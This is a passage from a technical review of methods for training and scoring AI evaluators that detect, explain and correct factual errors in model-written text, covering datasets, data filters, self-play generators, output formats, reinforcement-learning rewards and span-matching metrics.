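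The researchers had GPT-4.1 check their test set, InFi-Check-FG, for each of these problems separately and discard any example that failed. People then checked 140 of the examples and found problems in 2, both labeled "no error".

### Errors that people found and fixed

Human edits to existing texts avoid some of these problems. USB, an older dataset of Wikipedia articles and summaries, has two versions of each summary. Annotators made the second version by removing whatever the article didn't support from the first, changing as little as possible. They also linked each sentence in the edited version to the article sentences that support it. Comparing the versions shows where each error is and how to correct it, and the links give the evidence, but anyone building training data from USB would have to add error types and explanations.

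In one USB example, a summary dates the film *Blue Story* to 2018. The article gives the year as 2019, but the edited summary drops the year. An evaluator trained on this example learns to delete a wrong date even when the source gives the right one. When an error is inserted deliberately, the original wording always supplies a replacement.

A bigger gap is that people wrote the USB summaries. In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) trained an early error-correcting tool on USB. The tool found 76% of the wrong words in held-out USB summaries, but only 40% in summaries that eight language models had written of news articles, medical conversations and Reddit posts. That share ranged from 24% to 57% depending on the model. The documents also differed from those in USB, so the drop isn't due to the change of writers alone. Precision was higher on the new summaries, at 95% compared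 with 87%, so the tool rarely flagged correct words but missed most errors.

DeFacto's free-text notes, by contrast, give people building an evaluator material for explanations, but Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that most of the notes need cleaning up first.

In RAGTruth, people marked the unsupported spans in responses that language models had actually written. A dataset like this is probably the best match for what an evaluator will face, but it is expensive to make. Xu and colleagues also point out that it is hard to control which errors turn up in natural text. A builder who needs 1,500 reversed causal or time links can ask a model to insert them, but might have to annotate a very large number of real summaries to find that many.

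### Filtering examples by their effect on a model

A builder can also add explanations to an existing dataset that has only yes-or-no labels. For FaithLens, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Think write its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each of 35,554 document-claim pairs. Three filters then removed about two thirds of the examples.

The label filter drops an example if the verdict differs from the dataset's label. It removed 14,258 examples, or 40%. The model reached an average macro-F1 of 84.4% on the paper's test sets, so such a high removal rate suggests that many of the examples were unusually hard or had wrong labels. The filter can't distinguish hard examples from mislabeled ones and discards both, so easy examples are more likely to remain.

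The explanation filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprised a language model is by a piece of text. If the text has n tokens and the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n)

For a single-token label, perplexity is 1 ÷ p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, so lower is better. A probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and 0.8 gives 1.25.

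Si and colleagues measured the perplexity of the correct label y twice, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train. The first time, Llama saw the document d, the claim c and DeepSeek's reasoning r. The second time, it also saw the explanation e. They kept the example only if:

perplexity(y | d, c, r, e) < perplexity(y | d, c, r)

The filter keeps an explanation only if it makes the right answer look more likely. For the drug trial, "The notice reports only what researchers expect" should pass. "The claim is unsupported" might also pass, because it nearly states the label, even though it explains nothing. The filter measures whether an explanation leads to the right verdict, so it can keep one that doesn't give a good reason.

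The diversity filter is more elaborate. The researchers grouped the document-claim pairs into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example from each as a probe. They then placed each candidate example in Llama's prompt as a demonstration and measured the perplexity of the correct label for all ten probes, with and without the demonstration. If s is the candidate and xᵢ is everything in probe i except its label yᵢ, the candidate helps with that probe when:

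perplexity(yᵢ | s, xᵢ) < perplexity(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A candidate example had to help with at least five probes. This requirement favours examples that are useful for several kinds of text, but it doesn't guarantee that the examples differ from one another, because two nearly identical ones could both pass.

| Filter removed from the pipeline | Examples it would have dropped | Average macro-F1 | Explanation score |
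|---|---|---|---|
| None (all filters in use) | – | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Label correctness | 14,258 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| Explanation quality | 4,363 | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| Diversity | 5,004 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| All three | 23,625 | 81.2 | 82.3 |

GPT-4.1 graded the explanations. The filters worked roughly as intended. The label filter had the largest effect on detection, and the explanation filter on explanations. Without the diversity filter, the standard deviation of scores across the 12 test sets was 6.4 points instead of 4.6.

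These gains are much larger than the gain from HAD's checklist, although the models, data and tests were too different for a direct comparison. FaithLens's data have no error spans, error types or corrections. For data that include them, a builder could adapt the label filter by asking a separate model to find the inserted error and keeping the example only if the model marks the same words. This would also discard some hard examples.

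### Errors or habits?

Inserted errors may have a recognisable style. For example, if the inserting model nearly always adds a flattering adjective when asked for outside information, an evaluator could learn to flag flattering adjectives without reading the source. It would still do very well on any test made by the same pipeline.

Bai and colleagues looked for crude cues of this kind by training Longformer, an older text classifier, on the same examples as their own evaluator, InFi-Checker. Longformer's balanced accuracy was only 25.65% on seven labels, where guessing would give about 14%, so very simple cues are unlikely. But Longformer predicted only a few of the labels, so it may have been too weak to learn subtler cues that a larger model could.

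A better check is to test on errors from a different source. InFi-Checker was also tested on InFi-Check-DS, another test set, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted all the errors, and on FRANK, whose errors come from real summarisation models. The table compares the balanced accuracy of the Qwen version of InFi-Checker with that of the best model prompted without special training.

| Test set | What the model had to get right | InFi-Checker | Best prompted model | Lead |
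|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFi-Check-FG | Exact error type | 92.34 | 64.69 (GPT-4o) | 27.65 |
| InFi-Check-DS | Exact error type | 81.53 | 45.28 (o3) | 36.25 |
| FRANK | Exact error type | 38.74 | 32.74 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 6.00 |
| InFi-Check-FG | Error or no error | 93.45 | 90.03 (GPT-4o) | 3.42 |
| FRANK | Error or no error | 80.83 | 78.16 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 2.67 |
| FRANK | Error or no error, allowing any annotator's label | 77.20 | 77.14 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 0.06 |

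The scoring rules differ, so the margins between systems are more informative than the scores themselves. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might score higher in every row.

InFi-Checker's lead grew when DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted the errors, so the model can't have relied only on patterns specific to GPT-4o and Claude. However, the Llama version recognised only 38% of entity errors on the new test set, InFi-Check-DS, compared with 90% on InFi-Check-FG. The new test set also used the same nine strategies for inserting errors. It therefore shows that the evaluator can handle errors inserted by a different model, but doesn't test it on errors those strategies don't produce.

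On FRANK, InFi-Checker's lead in naming exact error types shrank from 27.65 points to 6. Its lead in spotting errors fell from 3.42 points to 2.67, or to almost nothing under the more lenient scoring. So most of its large advantage on its own benchmark is in applying the pipeline's error types.

The two-label version of InFi-Checker gives a clearer sign that a model can learn habits that help it find inserted errors but apparently not real ones. Compared with the same Qwen model before training, it scored 31.5 points higher on InFi-Check-FG, which contains inserted errors, but 0.3 lower on FRANK, which contains real ones. The full version did improve on FRANK, so richer records may protect against this problem.

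InFi-Checker's false alarms also reflect how its training data was made. The Qwen version wrongly flagged 30 of the 252 correct texts in InFi-Check-FG, and it labeled 22 of those as entity or coreference errors. The pipeline creates these types of error by compressing phrases and merging sentences, which good summaries also do. Bai and colleagues' own review found that the model sometimes flags acceptable compression, such as using one exhibit to stand for a museum's whole list.

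HAD shows a similar pattern. On HADTest, the 14-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained was 26 points more accurate than GPT-4o at telling faulty outputs from correct ones. But it was about 2 points behind DeepSeek-V3 on the general part of HaluEval, which contains real model responses, and more than 4 points behind GPT-4o on FaithBench, which contains summaries by modern language models. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic errors can't capture the full variety of natural ones. A builder who trains on inserted errors should set aside some natural ones for testing from the start, because almost any evaluator will score well on a test set from the same pipeline.

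### Letting the generator adapt

Inserted errors may also become too easy for the evaluator. Once it catches nearly all of them, training on more of the same kind will improve it little. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the error generator as well as the detector. Both start as copies of the same small model.

The generator receives a question and some passages, and has to write a plausible answer that the passages contradict or don't support. The detector then tries to spot the problem ten times. The generator's reward depends on how often the detector succeeds:

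- if the detector never succeeds, the reward is 0
- otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the detector's success rate

The generator gets a reward of 0.7 for an error that the detector catches three times out of ten, and no reward for one that it always catches. An error that the detector never catches also gets no reward, because it may be too hard to learn from or may not be an error at all. After a round of training the generator this way, the researchers freeze it and train the detector on the generator's new errors, mixed with faithful answers. Then they repeat the process.

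The generator can earn a reward without making an error, because the detector will rarely flag a correct answer. Yang and colleagues therefore give a reward only if the response leaves out the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the passages. They also penalize refusals and evasive answers. When they removed the first of these safeguards, none of the ten responses they checked by hand contained an error. With all the safeguards in place, nine out of ten did, which is a large difference, though the sample is tiny.

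An experiment compared the trained generator with one that stayed fixed, to test whether the training mattered. The figures are a 4-billion-parameter detector's average macro-F1 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 test sets.

| | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator keeps learning | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Generator stays the same | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

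Yang and colleagues conclude that the later gains come from improvements in the generator. The comparison supports this, though a fall of nearly ten points looks more like training going wrong than a detector running out of useful examples. FaithLens, which is twice the size and learned from a stronger model's explanations, scored 86.4 on the same tests.

Self-play also helped when added to human labels. One round raised the average F1 of a detector based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on RAGTruth's human annotations from 78.9% to 80.5% on RAGTruth's test set. Another version, which started without human-written reasoning and learned to write out its own before answering, reached only 74.3% after three rounds. So the adaptive errors didn't replace annotated natural ones, at least on a test set that closely resembled the annotations.

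Yang and colleagues found that small generators struggle to mark their own errors correctly, so the synthetic examples have only yes-or-no labels. This is a serious gap for a fine-grained evaluator. The safeguards also exclude some important errors. Suppose the question is what researchers expect the drug to do, and the known answer is "cut relapses". The response "The drug cut relapses" contains the known answer and names nothing new, so the generator gets no reward for it, even though it presents a forecast as a fact.

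A possible remedy is to have the generator edit a correct answer instead of writing a new one, though the paper doesn't test this. Comparing the two versions would give each error's location and correction, as in the other pipelines, and the detector's success rate could still set the difficulty. The builder would need a different way to check that each edit created an error.

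## Training a model to find, explain and correct errors

A developer who has training examples must still decide what the model should output when it checks a text. It could rewrite the text, fill in a report or just label each word. The choice affects how much computation each check takes, how many errors the model can report, and how easily a person or program can verify the answer.

The table shows a perfect answer for the drug-trial sentence, "The trial enrolled 421 patients at nine hospitals and the drug cut relapses," in each of five existing designs.

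| Evaluator | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| FAVA | The whole sentence, with tags that delete "421", insert "412" and name the error type, and similar tags for the claim about relapses |
| GenAudit | Evidence: sentences 1 and 2. Revision: "The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals and researchers expect the drug to cut relapses." |
| HAD | Type: contradiction with input content. Span: "421". Correction: the sentence with "412" |
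| InFi-Checker | One entry for the sentence, with evidence, an explanation, a correction and a type for the more obvious error |
| LettuceDetect | "421" and "the drug cut relapses" labelled as unsupported, and all other words as supported |

### Rewriting the text

FAVA's search component finds five Wikipedia passages related to the text. A fine-tuned version of Llama2-Chat 7B, a 2023 model, then copies out the text, tagging each edit it makes. The format can hold any number of errors, each with its own type and correction. A program can easily check for unmarked changes by undoing the tagged edits and comparing the result with the original text. But the model has to write out every correct word, which is wasteful for a long text with one error. The output also doesn't show which of the five passages justified an edit.

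Mishra and colleagues tested how well FAVA detects errors in texts by ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat 70B, though the results are now dated. The table gives F1 scores (%) for detecting which types of error a sentence contains and for detecting whether it contains any error.

| Evaluator | Type, ChatGPT texts | Type, Llama texts | Any error, ChatGPT texts | Any error, Llama texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | 48.1 | 47.2 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
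| GPT-4 | 34.2 | 42.5 | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| ChatGPT with search | 24.4 | 27.8 | 64.8 | 72.8 |
| ChatGPT | 18.8 | 24.1 | 50.1 | 68.4 |
| FActScore | – | – | 67.7 | 71.2 |

FAVA did best in every comparison, though GPT-4 had no search results because providing them would have cost too much. FAVA's results varied widely by error type. For invented claims, its F1 was 16.7% on the ChatGPT texts and 52.2% on the Llama texts. Checking such claims often requires searching many more than five passages. The choice of passages also affected FAVA's edits. When it edited biographies using one retrieved passage, their FActScore rose by 1.7 points, compared with 4.5 points using five passages and 7.6 when one of the five was the opening of the subject's Wikipedia article.

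GenAudit checks a summary against a supplied document, so it needs no search. Krishna and colleagues number the document's sentences and give the model one summary sentence to check, along with those before it. The model returns the numbers of the evidence sentences and a revised version of the summary sentence. A program then compares the two versions to find the changes, so no edit can go unmarked. Citing evidence by number is also quick and prevents the model from misquoting the source.

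The weakness of this format is that any harmless rewording looks like an error. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-4 four worked examples and asked it to revise the same summaries as GenAudit's main model, a fine-tuned Flan-UL2. Both found about 40% of the wrong words. But GPT-4 added 8.8% more words to the summaries, compared with 0.2% for Flan-UL2. Only 28.5% of the words GPT-4 changed had been wrong, compared with 95% for Flan-UL2. FAVA did poorly on these summaries, with a recall of 14% and a precision of 31%.

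The base model made a large difference too. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the same data, and the models' F1 for finding wrong words in the human-written USB summaries ranged from 51% for Llama2-7B to 82% for Flan-T5-XXL. Results on USB also did not predict how well a model would transfer. Mistral-7B's precision fell from 73% on USB to 45% on summaries by language models, while Flan-UL2's rose. Builders should therefore compare base models on the kind of text the evaluator will check.

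Long documents take up a lot of memory during training, so Krishna and colleagues shortened them by removing sections with no evidence for any sentence in the summary. This only works when the evidence is already known, so the training documents may be easier to search than real ones.

### Catching more errors at the cost of false alarms

A reviewer of medical summaries may prefer an evaluator that flags too much to one that misses errors. GenAudit has a setting for this that doesn't require retraining. The setting uses the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens as it generates text.

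The model first writes its revision in the usual way, and the program then goes through it from left to right. If a token's probability is at or below a threshold, τ, the program replaces it with the model's next most likely token and has the model finish the sentence from there. The program keeps only the change at that position, then moves on to the next token.

Suppose the notice says that 412 patients enrolled at nine hospitals, and the generator writes "The trial enrolled 421 patients at ten hospitals." The model's first revision corrects the number of patients but not the number of hospitals. The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, each word is one token, and changing one word doesn't affect the probabilities of the others.

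| Word in the first revision | Probability | Model's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| "enrolled" | 0.85 | "recruited" |
| "412" | 0.97 | "421" |
| "ten" | 0.70 | "nine" |

Raising the threshold changes more words:

| τ | Words changed from the generator's text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | "421" | 100% | 50% |
| 0.75 | "421", "ten" | 100% | 100% |
| 0.90 | "421", "ten", "enrolled" | 67% | 100% |

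At a threshold of 0.90, the program replaces "enrolled" with "recruited", which is a false alarm because "enrolled" was fine. At 0.98, it would also replace the correct "412" with "421", bringing back the original error. A high threshold can therefore undo good corrections, so it may be safer to highlight the extra changes for a reviewer than to apply them automatically.

Krishna and colleagues found that raising the threshold increased recall from about 40% to 60% on summaries by language models, but reduced precision from 95% to 40%. About 4% of the words in those summaries were wrong. In 10,000 words, the evaluator would find about 240 of the 400 wrong words instead of 160, but false alarms would rise from about 8 to 360. Flagging extra words at random would be much worse, reducing precision to about 28% while raising recall only to 43%. Raising the threshold also worked better than flagging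 the low-probability words without letting the model try another continuation.

### Filling in a report

HAD writes three fields in a fixed order: the error type, the wrong span and a corrected version of the whole text. This format is simpler to process than a tagged rewrite, but the model can report only one error and doesn't cite evidence. Xu and colleagues trained it by ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 models. The table shows results on HADTest, which they made with the same pipeline as the training data.

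| Model | Type accuracy | Span F1 | Correction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAD-14B | 83.05 | 76.01 | 77.97 |
| HAD-7B | 81.76 | 72.52 | 74.05 |
| GPT-4o | 40.30 | 57.79 | 62.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.72 | 48.15 | 45.37 |
| FAVA | – | 36.56 | 66.29 |

The numbers are percentages. The two F1 scores measure word overlap and cover only the half of the test set that contains errors. Halving the model's size lowered scores by less than 4 points on every measure, so the smaller version may be the better choice.

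The 83.05% accuracy is uncertain, because the same paper's results by error type imply an accuracy of 76.2%, calculated from HAD-14B's recall for each type and the number of examples. HAD-14B correctly identified 83% of baseless additions, 67% of omissions and 63% of contradictions with the input, but only 17% of factual inference errors, which often require knowledge that isn't in the input.

InFi-Checker writes a longer report, with a separate entry for each sentence, so a reviewer can read the evidence, explanation and correction side by side. The drawbacks are the report's length and the risk of formatting errors. Bai and colleagues found that a program could parse 92.9% of the Llama version's reports and 94.6% of the Qwen version's. Nearly half of the failures occurred because the report was cut off at the 4,096-token limit. Fine-tuning greatly improved the formatting, at least for Llama,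 which produced parseable reports only 24% of the time when given just a prompt and one example.

Checking the 519 texts in InFi-Check-FG cost about $4 with InFi-Checker, $12.40 with o3 and $23.90 with GPT-5, both OpenAI models from 2025. InFi-Checker's cost assumes a graphics processor at $0.80 an hour. At 34 seconds per text, the full set takes almost five hours, which matches the cost if the processor handles one text at a time. Handling several together should be cheaper. Si and colleagues, who assume the same hourly price, report a cost of $0.10 for 1,200 claims with FaithLens, or less than half a second per claim. FaithLens writes out its reasoning, so that speed is plausible only if it checks many claims at once. The two costs are therefore little evidence of which design is cheaper.

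### Labelling each word

LettuceDetect, which Ádám Kovács and Gábor Recski released in 2025, reads the source and the output together and labels each output token as supported or unsupported. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder model, which analyses text but doesn't generate it, so LettuceDetect doesn't write explanations or corrections. The large version has about 0.4 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for FAVA and InFi-Checker.

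LettuceDetect, a token classifier, needs little compute and can mark any number of errors. Its labels are attached to exact positions in the text. A generative model that quotes a wrong word may misquote it, or the word may appear twice, so that a program can't tell which occurrence was flagged. But LettuceDetect's labels don't help a reviewer decide whether a flag is right, and they don't include a correction. A token classifier could screen every text and send only the flagged passages to a model that writes reports, although any error missed in the screening would never reach the second model.

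Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, tried to make a small encoder show its evidence as well. Their model hides one output token at a time and finds the source token that best fits the gap. It measures fit by cosine similarity, which is how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the best match scores below 0.68, the model flags the hidden token. Otherwise it treats the token as supported and uses the matching source token as the evidence.

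The researchers trained the encoder on RAGTruth's error spans to find strong matches for supported spans and weak ones for unsupported spans, which didn't require anyone to label the matching evidence. The table gives character-level scores (%) for their model, LettuceDetect, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that lists the wrong spans.

| Model | Question answering: precision / recall / F1 | Summaries: precision / recall / F1 |
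|---|---|---|
| Yamada and Arase | 40.9 / 82.7 / 54.8 | 42.8 / 38.0 / 40.3 |
| LettuceDetect | 66.9 / 62.1 / 64.4 | 60.2 / 35.5 / 44.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 45.0 / 35.6 / 39.8 | 64.1 / 37.9 / 47.6 |

The aligned model finds many more errors in answers to questions but also raises many more false alarms. One author also checked the evidence for 700 words. For 77% of the supported words, the best match was either the exact evidence or a token in a relevant sentence. But of 41 words that contradicted the source, the model missed 32 and gave useful evidence for only 5.

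The design may explain why contradictions are so hard to detect. When the model hides "421" in "enrolled 421 patients", the "412" in the source fits the gap well. This produces a high score, so the model accepts "421" without ever comparing it with "412". Adding that comparison could catch wrong numbers, but it would also flag many accurate paraphrases.

### Does writing an explanation improve the verdict?

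A written explanation is useful to a reviewer and may also help the model reach the right answer. Bai and colleagues tested this by removing parts of InFi-Checker's report. The table shows the Llama version's balanced accuracy (%) on InFi-Check-FG at naming the exact error type, or the absence of an error.

| Explanation and correction | Evidence | Sentence-by-sentence analysis | Balanced accuracy |
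|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90.91 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 75.02 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 69.85 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 61.17 |
| No | Yes | No | 53.76 |
| Yes | No | No | 36.95 |
| No | No | Yes | 30.02 |
| No | No | No | 20.59 |

Removing the explanation and correction lowered the model's score for naming the right error type by 16 points. With the rest of the report in place, adding back only the explanation gave 86.30%, and adding back only the correction gave 83.17%, so each helped. But removing the evidence lowered the score by 21 points, and removing the sentence-by-sentence analysis lowered it by 30. For this task, going through every sentence and finding the relevant part of the source therefore mattered more than explaining the decision.

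The drop to 20.59% probably exaggerates the value of the report. Without any fine-tuning, Llama scored 17.66%, or 23.79% when its prompt included an example, so the label-only version seems to have learned almost nothing. Even Longformer, the much older classifier, reached 25.65% after training on the same labels. Different training settings might have produced a much stronger label-only model.

The report could improve the verdict in two ways. InFi-Checker names the error type last, so it can use the evidence and explanation it has just written. The benefit could also come from training, because a full report shows the model which words are wrong, which source sentences matter and how they conflict, while a label such as "entity error" gives it very little to learn from. Bai and colleagues' ablations changed both the training examples and what the model wrote during the test, so they can't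 separate these effects.

Other results suggest that writing a report isn't enough by itself to improve error detection. When Bai and colleagues prompted an untrained Qwen3-8B to use the InFi-Check format, its average macro-F1 on six other benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 73.6% when they asked for a simple verdict. But an untrained model may write poor reports, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from writing good ones.

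More training text isn't always better either. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find error spans in RAGTruth. In one experiment, they gave a much larger model the correct spans and asked it to write reasoning that led to them. A small model trained on 10,000 of these examples reached a span F1 of 50.1%, well below the 58.7% of their basic fine-tuned model. InFi-Checker also learned from explanations written by a model with access to the answer, but that model had planned the errors itself. In the *SOPO* experiment, people had marked the errors, so the larger model had to guess why they chose those exact words, and some of its reasons may have been poor.

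Training on explanations alone also transferred badly to other benchmarks. Bai and colleagues trained a version of InFi-Checker to explain errors without citing evidence or going through each sentence. Its average macro-F1 on the six other benchmarks was 64.5%, only about 2 points above untrained Llama, while the full version scored 77.5%.

A fairer test would train two models on reports with identical content, but put the verdict first for one model and last for the other. A model that gives its verdict first can't use an explanation it hasn't written yet. If that model did just as well as the other, the benefit would have to come from training, and a builder could save a lot of money by stopping the model after the verdict whenever it finds no error.

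### Rewarding the right spans

Reinforcement learning suits span detection because a program can score each of the model's attempts. Su and colleagues introduced an early example, RL4HS, in 2025, and Dong and colleagues built on it with SOPO.

In both methods, the reward is based on span F1. SOPO uses this formula:

- reward = 1, if the model marks nothing and the text has no errors
- reward = F1 of the marked characters, otherwise

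The first line is needed to give the model credit for leaving a correct text alone, because F1 is undefined when there are no wrong characters and the model marks none. If the model marks anything in a correct text, the second line sets its score to 0.

The drug-trial sentence has 24 wrong characters, 3 in "421" and 21 in "the drug cut relapses". The possible rewards include:

| What the model marks | Precision | Recall | Reward |
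|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only "the drug cut relapses" | 1 | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| Only "421" | 1 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0 |

This reward gives far more weight to long errors than to short ones. A model that misses the wrong enrolment figure still gets 0.93. A developer who cares about numbers and names could weight every error equally instead, although neither method does this.

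The training algorithm, GRPO, asks the model for a group of answers to the same example and compares their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts earn 0.93, 0.22, 0 and 0, the average is 0.29, so only the first becomes more likely. If all four earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the example. This is common with difficult texts, especially when the error is only a few words long and a small mistake in marking where it starts or ends ruins the score.

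The reward also encourages the model to be cautious about marking errors. Marking nothing in a correct text earns a full point, while even a good attempt at marking a faulty text may earn only 0.6 because its boundaries differ from the annotator's. RL4HS corrects for this imbalance with class-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), a variant of GRPO that takes into account whether the text contains an error.

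For difficult examples, SOPO adds a teacher, a frozen model with 80 billion parameters. When the smaller model does badly, the teacher may comment on its reasoning and ask a guiding question without revealing the answer. For the drug trial, it might ask whether the notice describes a result or an expectation. The smaller model then tries again.

To stop the model from relying on hints, SOPO averages the rewards from all its attempts and reduces the average for each extra attempt:

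final reward = average reward × (1 − penalty × number of extra attempts)

The factor in brackets can't fall below zero. With a penalty of 0.1, a model that scores 0.2, gets a hint and then scores 0.8 ends up with 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. It would have received 0.8 if it had scored 0.8 on its first attempt. The teacher is used only in training, so checking a text later takes no extra computation.

The table gives the character-level scores (%) that Dong and colleagues report on RAGTruth. They adjusted the published RL4HS scores to make the comparison fairer.

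| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO, 4B | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| Same base model with CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| Same base model with GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Same base model, fine-tuning only | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| o3, prompted | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
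| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

The GRPO row shows that the model became more cautious, with precision 9 points higher than after fine-tuning alone but recall almost 5 points lower. CAPO recovered most of the lost recall, and SOPO recovered nearly all of it while keeping the higher precision.

SOPO's lead over the other methods seems real but may be specific to this set-up. Over ten test runs, it beat CAPO by an average of 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 5.8. But Dong and colleagues repeated only the testing, so they don't know how much the result would vary if they retrained the models. SOPO also beat GRPO by only 0.4 points when they used Qwen3-8B, an older and larger base model.

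Reinforcement learning mostly improved how accurately the model located errors. On the simpler task of detecting whether a response contained any error, SOPO had an F1 of 84.8%, compared with 84.7% for the model with fine-tuning alone. Developers who only need to filter out faulty texts could probably skip reinforcement learning.

The comparison with GPT-5 and o3 is less informative. These 2025 models were only prompted, while SOPO was trained on thousands of RAGTruth annotations, so part of its lead must come from learning how RAGTruth's annotators chose spans. LettuceDetect is a tougher comparison because it was trained on the same kind of labels. It came within 4.4 points of SOPO with about a tenth of the parameters, and scored slightly higher on question answering (64.4% to 63.9%). It also labels the text directly, while SOPO first writes about 1,700 tokens of reasoning. SOPO's extra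 computation is easiest to justify for summaries, where it scored 55.7% and LettuceDetect scored 44.6%.

The kind of help the teacher gives also matters. SOPO's F1 fell from 63.3% to 61.7% when the teacher could reveal the answer, and to 59.5% when it commented on the reasoning without asking a question. Revealing the answer produced higher rewards early in training, but the model did worse on new texts. Results on held-out examples are therefore a better measure of a teacher than the training reward.

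### Rewarding explanations that help a weaker model

A program can't score an explanation by counting characters, so FaithLens tests whether the explanation helps another model. Si and colleagues give the source document, the claim and FaithLens's explanation to an untrained Llama-3.1-8B, which they call a novice. The explanation gets 1 point if the novice then reaches the correct verdict, and 0 otherwise.

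FaithLens also earns a point for giving the correct verdict itself and another for using the required format:

total reward = verdict + explanation + format

Suppose the claim is that the drug cut relapses, and FaithLens correctly calls it unsupported. The explanation "The notice reports only what researchers expect" would probably lead the novice to the same verdict, for a total of 3. If the explanation were "The notice discusses relapses", the novice might accept the claim, which would lower the total to 2.

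Si and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without this reward. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only where the model's verdict was correct.

| Training | Average macro-F1 of verdicts | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with all three rewards | 86.4 | 90.4 |

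Rewarding FaithLens for correct verdicts improved detection by about 3 points but hardly changed the explanations. Adding the explanation reward raised the explanation score from 84.7 to 90.4 but improved detection by only 0.7 points. That small gain makes sense if the model has already worked out its answer before it writes the explanation. FaithLens writes out its reasoning first, and GPT-4.1 gave that reasoning a score of only 75.5 when grading it as an explanation. The reasoning and the explanation seem to serve different purposes, so it is reasonable to have the model write both but show users only the explanation.

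The reward, like the explanation filter for FaithLens's training data, can accept an explanation that doesn't give a true reason. The novice may also reach the right verdict without help. Llama's average macro-F1 was 56.3% before training, so it already judged many claims correctly, and for those an explanation earns the point as long as it doesn't mislead. A stricter version could run the novice with and without the explanation, and give the point only when the explanation changes a wrong verdict to a right one. That would double the number of novice runs and give no reward for good explanations of claims the novice already judges correctly.

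FaithLens gives only a verdict and an explanation, while SOPO gives only spans and its reasoning. Both methods use GRPO, so their rewards could be combined in one evaluator, but the builder would have to decide how to weight exact spans against helpful explanations. The ablation suggests checking each output separately during training, because rewarding one may barely improve the other.

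## Measuring whether the evaluator finds the right errors

To test detection, researchers compare the passages an evaluator flags with a reference list of errors that people marked or the test's builders inserted. The score depends on how closely the two have to match and on whether the list is complete. Some widely used lists have turned out to have large gaps.

### One answer, four scores

The earlier drug-trial sentence reads, "The trial enrolled 421 patients at nine hospitals and the drug cut relapses." Suppose the reference marks "421" and "cut relapses" as errors, and the evaluator marks "421 patients" and "nine hospitals". The evaluator has found the error in the number but included an extra word, missed the error about relapses, and wrongly marked the hospitals.

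| What counts as a match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same span | 0 of 2 spans | 0 of 2 spans | 0 |
| The same word | 1 of 4 words | 1 of 3 words | 0.29 |
| Any overlap between two spans | 1 of 2 spans | 1 of 2 spans | 0.50 |
| The same sentence | 1 of 1 sentence | 1 of 1 sentence | 1.00 |

In the second row, the evaluator marked four words, the reference has three, and only "421" is in both. Precision is therefore 1/4 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 2 × (1/4 × 1/3) ÷ (1/4 + 1/3) = 2/7, or about 0.29.

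Exact matching makes sense when a program will act on the span without human review. If the program replaced "421 patients" with "412", the sentence would read that the trial "enrolled 412 at nine hospitals". Word overlap suits a tool that highlights text for a reader, because it counts both extra and missing words.

Counting any overlap is reasonable when a reviewer only needs to know where to look, and it gives short and long errors equal weight. But an evaluator could get a perfect score by marking the whole sentence as one span, which overlaps both errors. Sentence-level scoring suits a system that deletes or regenerates whole sentences, but in this example it gives the evaluator a perfect score despite a missed error and a false alarm.

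Many benchmarks count characters instead of words. The evaluator marked 26 characters, the reference has 15, and they share the three in "421", so F1 is only 0.15. This scoring lowers F1 most for short errors. If "421" were the only error and the evaluator marked "421 patients", F1 would be 0.40, though few reviewers would object to the extra word.

Testers also have to decide how to combine results across texts. Suppose an evaluator correctly marks a three-character wrong number in each of nine texts but misses a 200-character invented passage in a tenth. Its average F1 per text is 0.90. If the tester pools the characters from all ten texts, recall is 27 out of 227, or 12%, and F1 drops to 0.21. Pooling is fair if long inventions matter more than wrong digits, which depends on the use.

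### The right type in the right sentence

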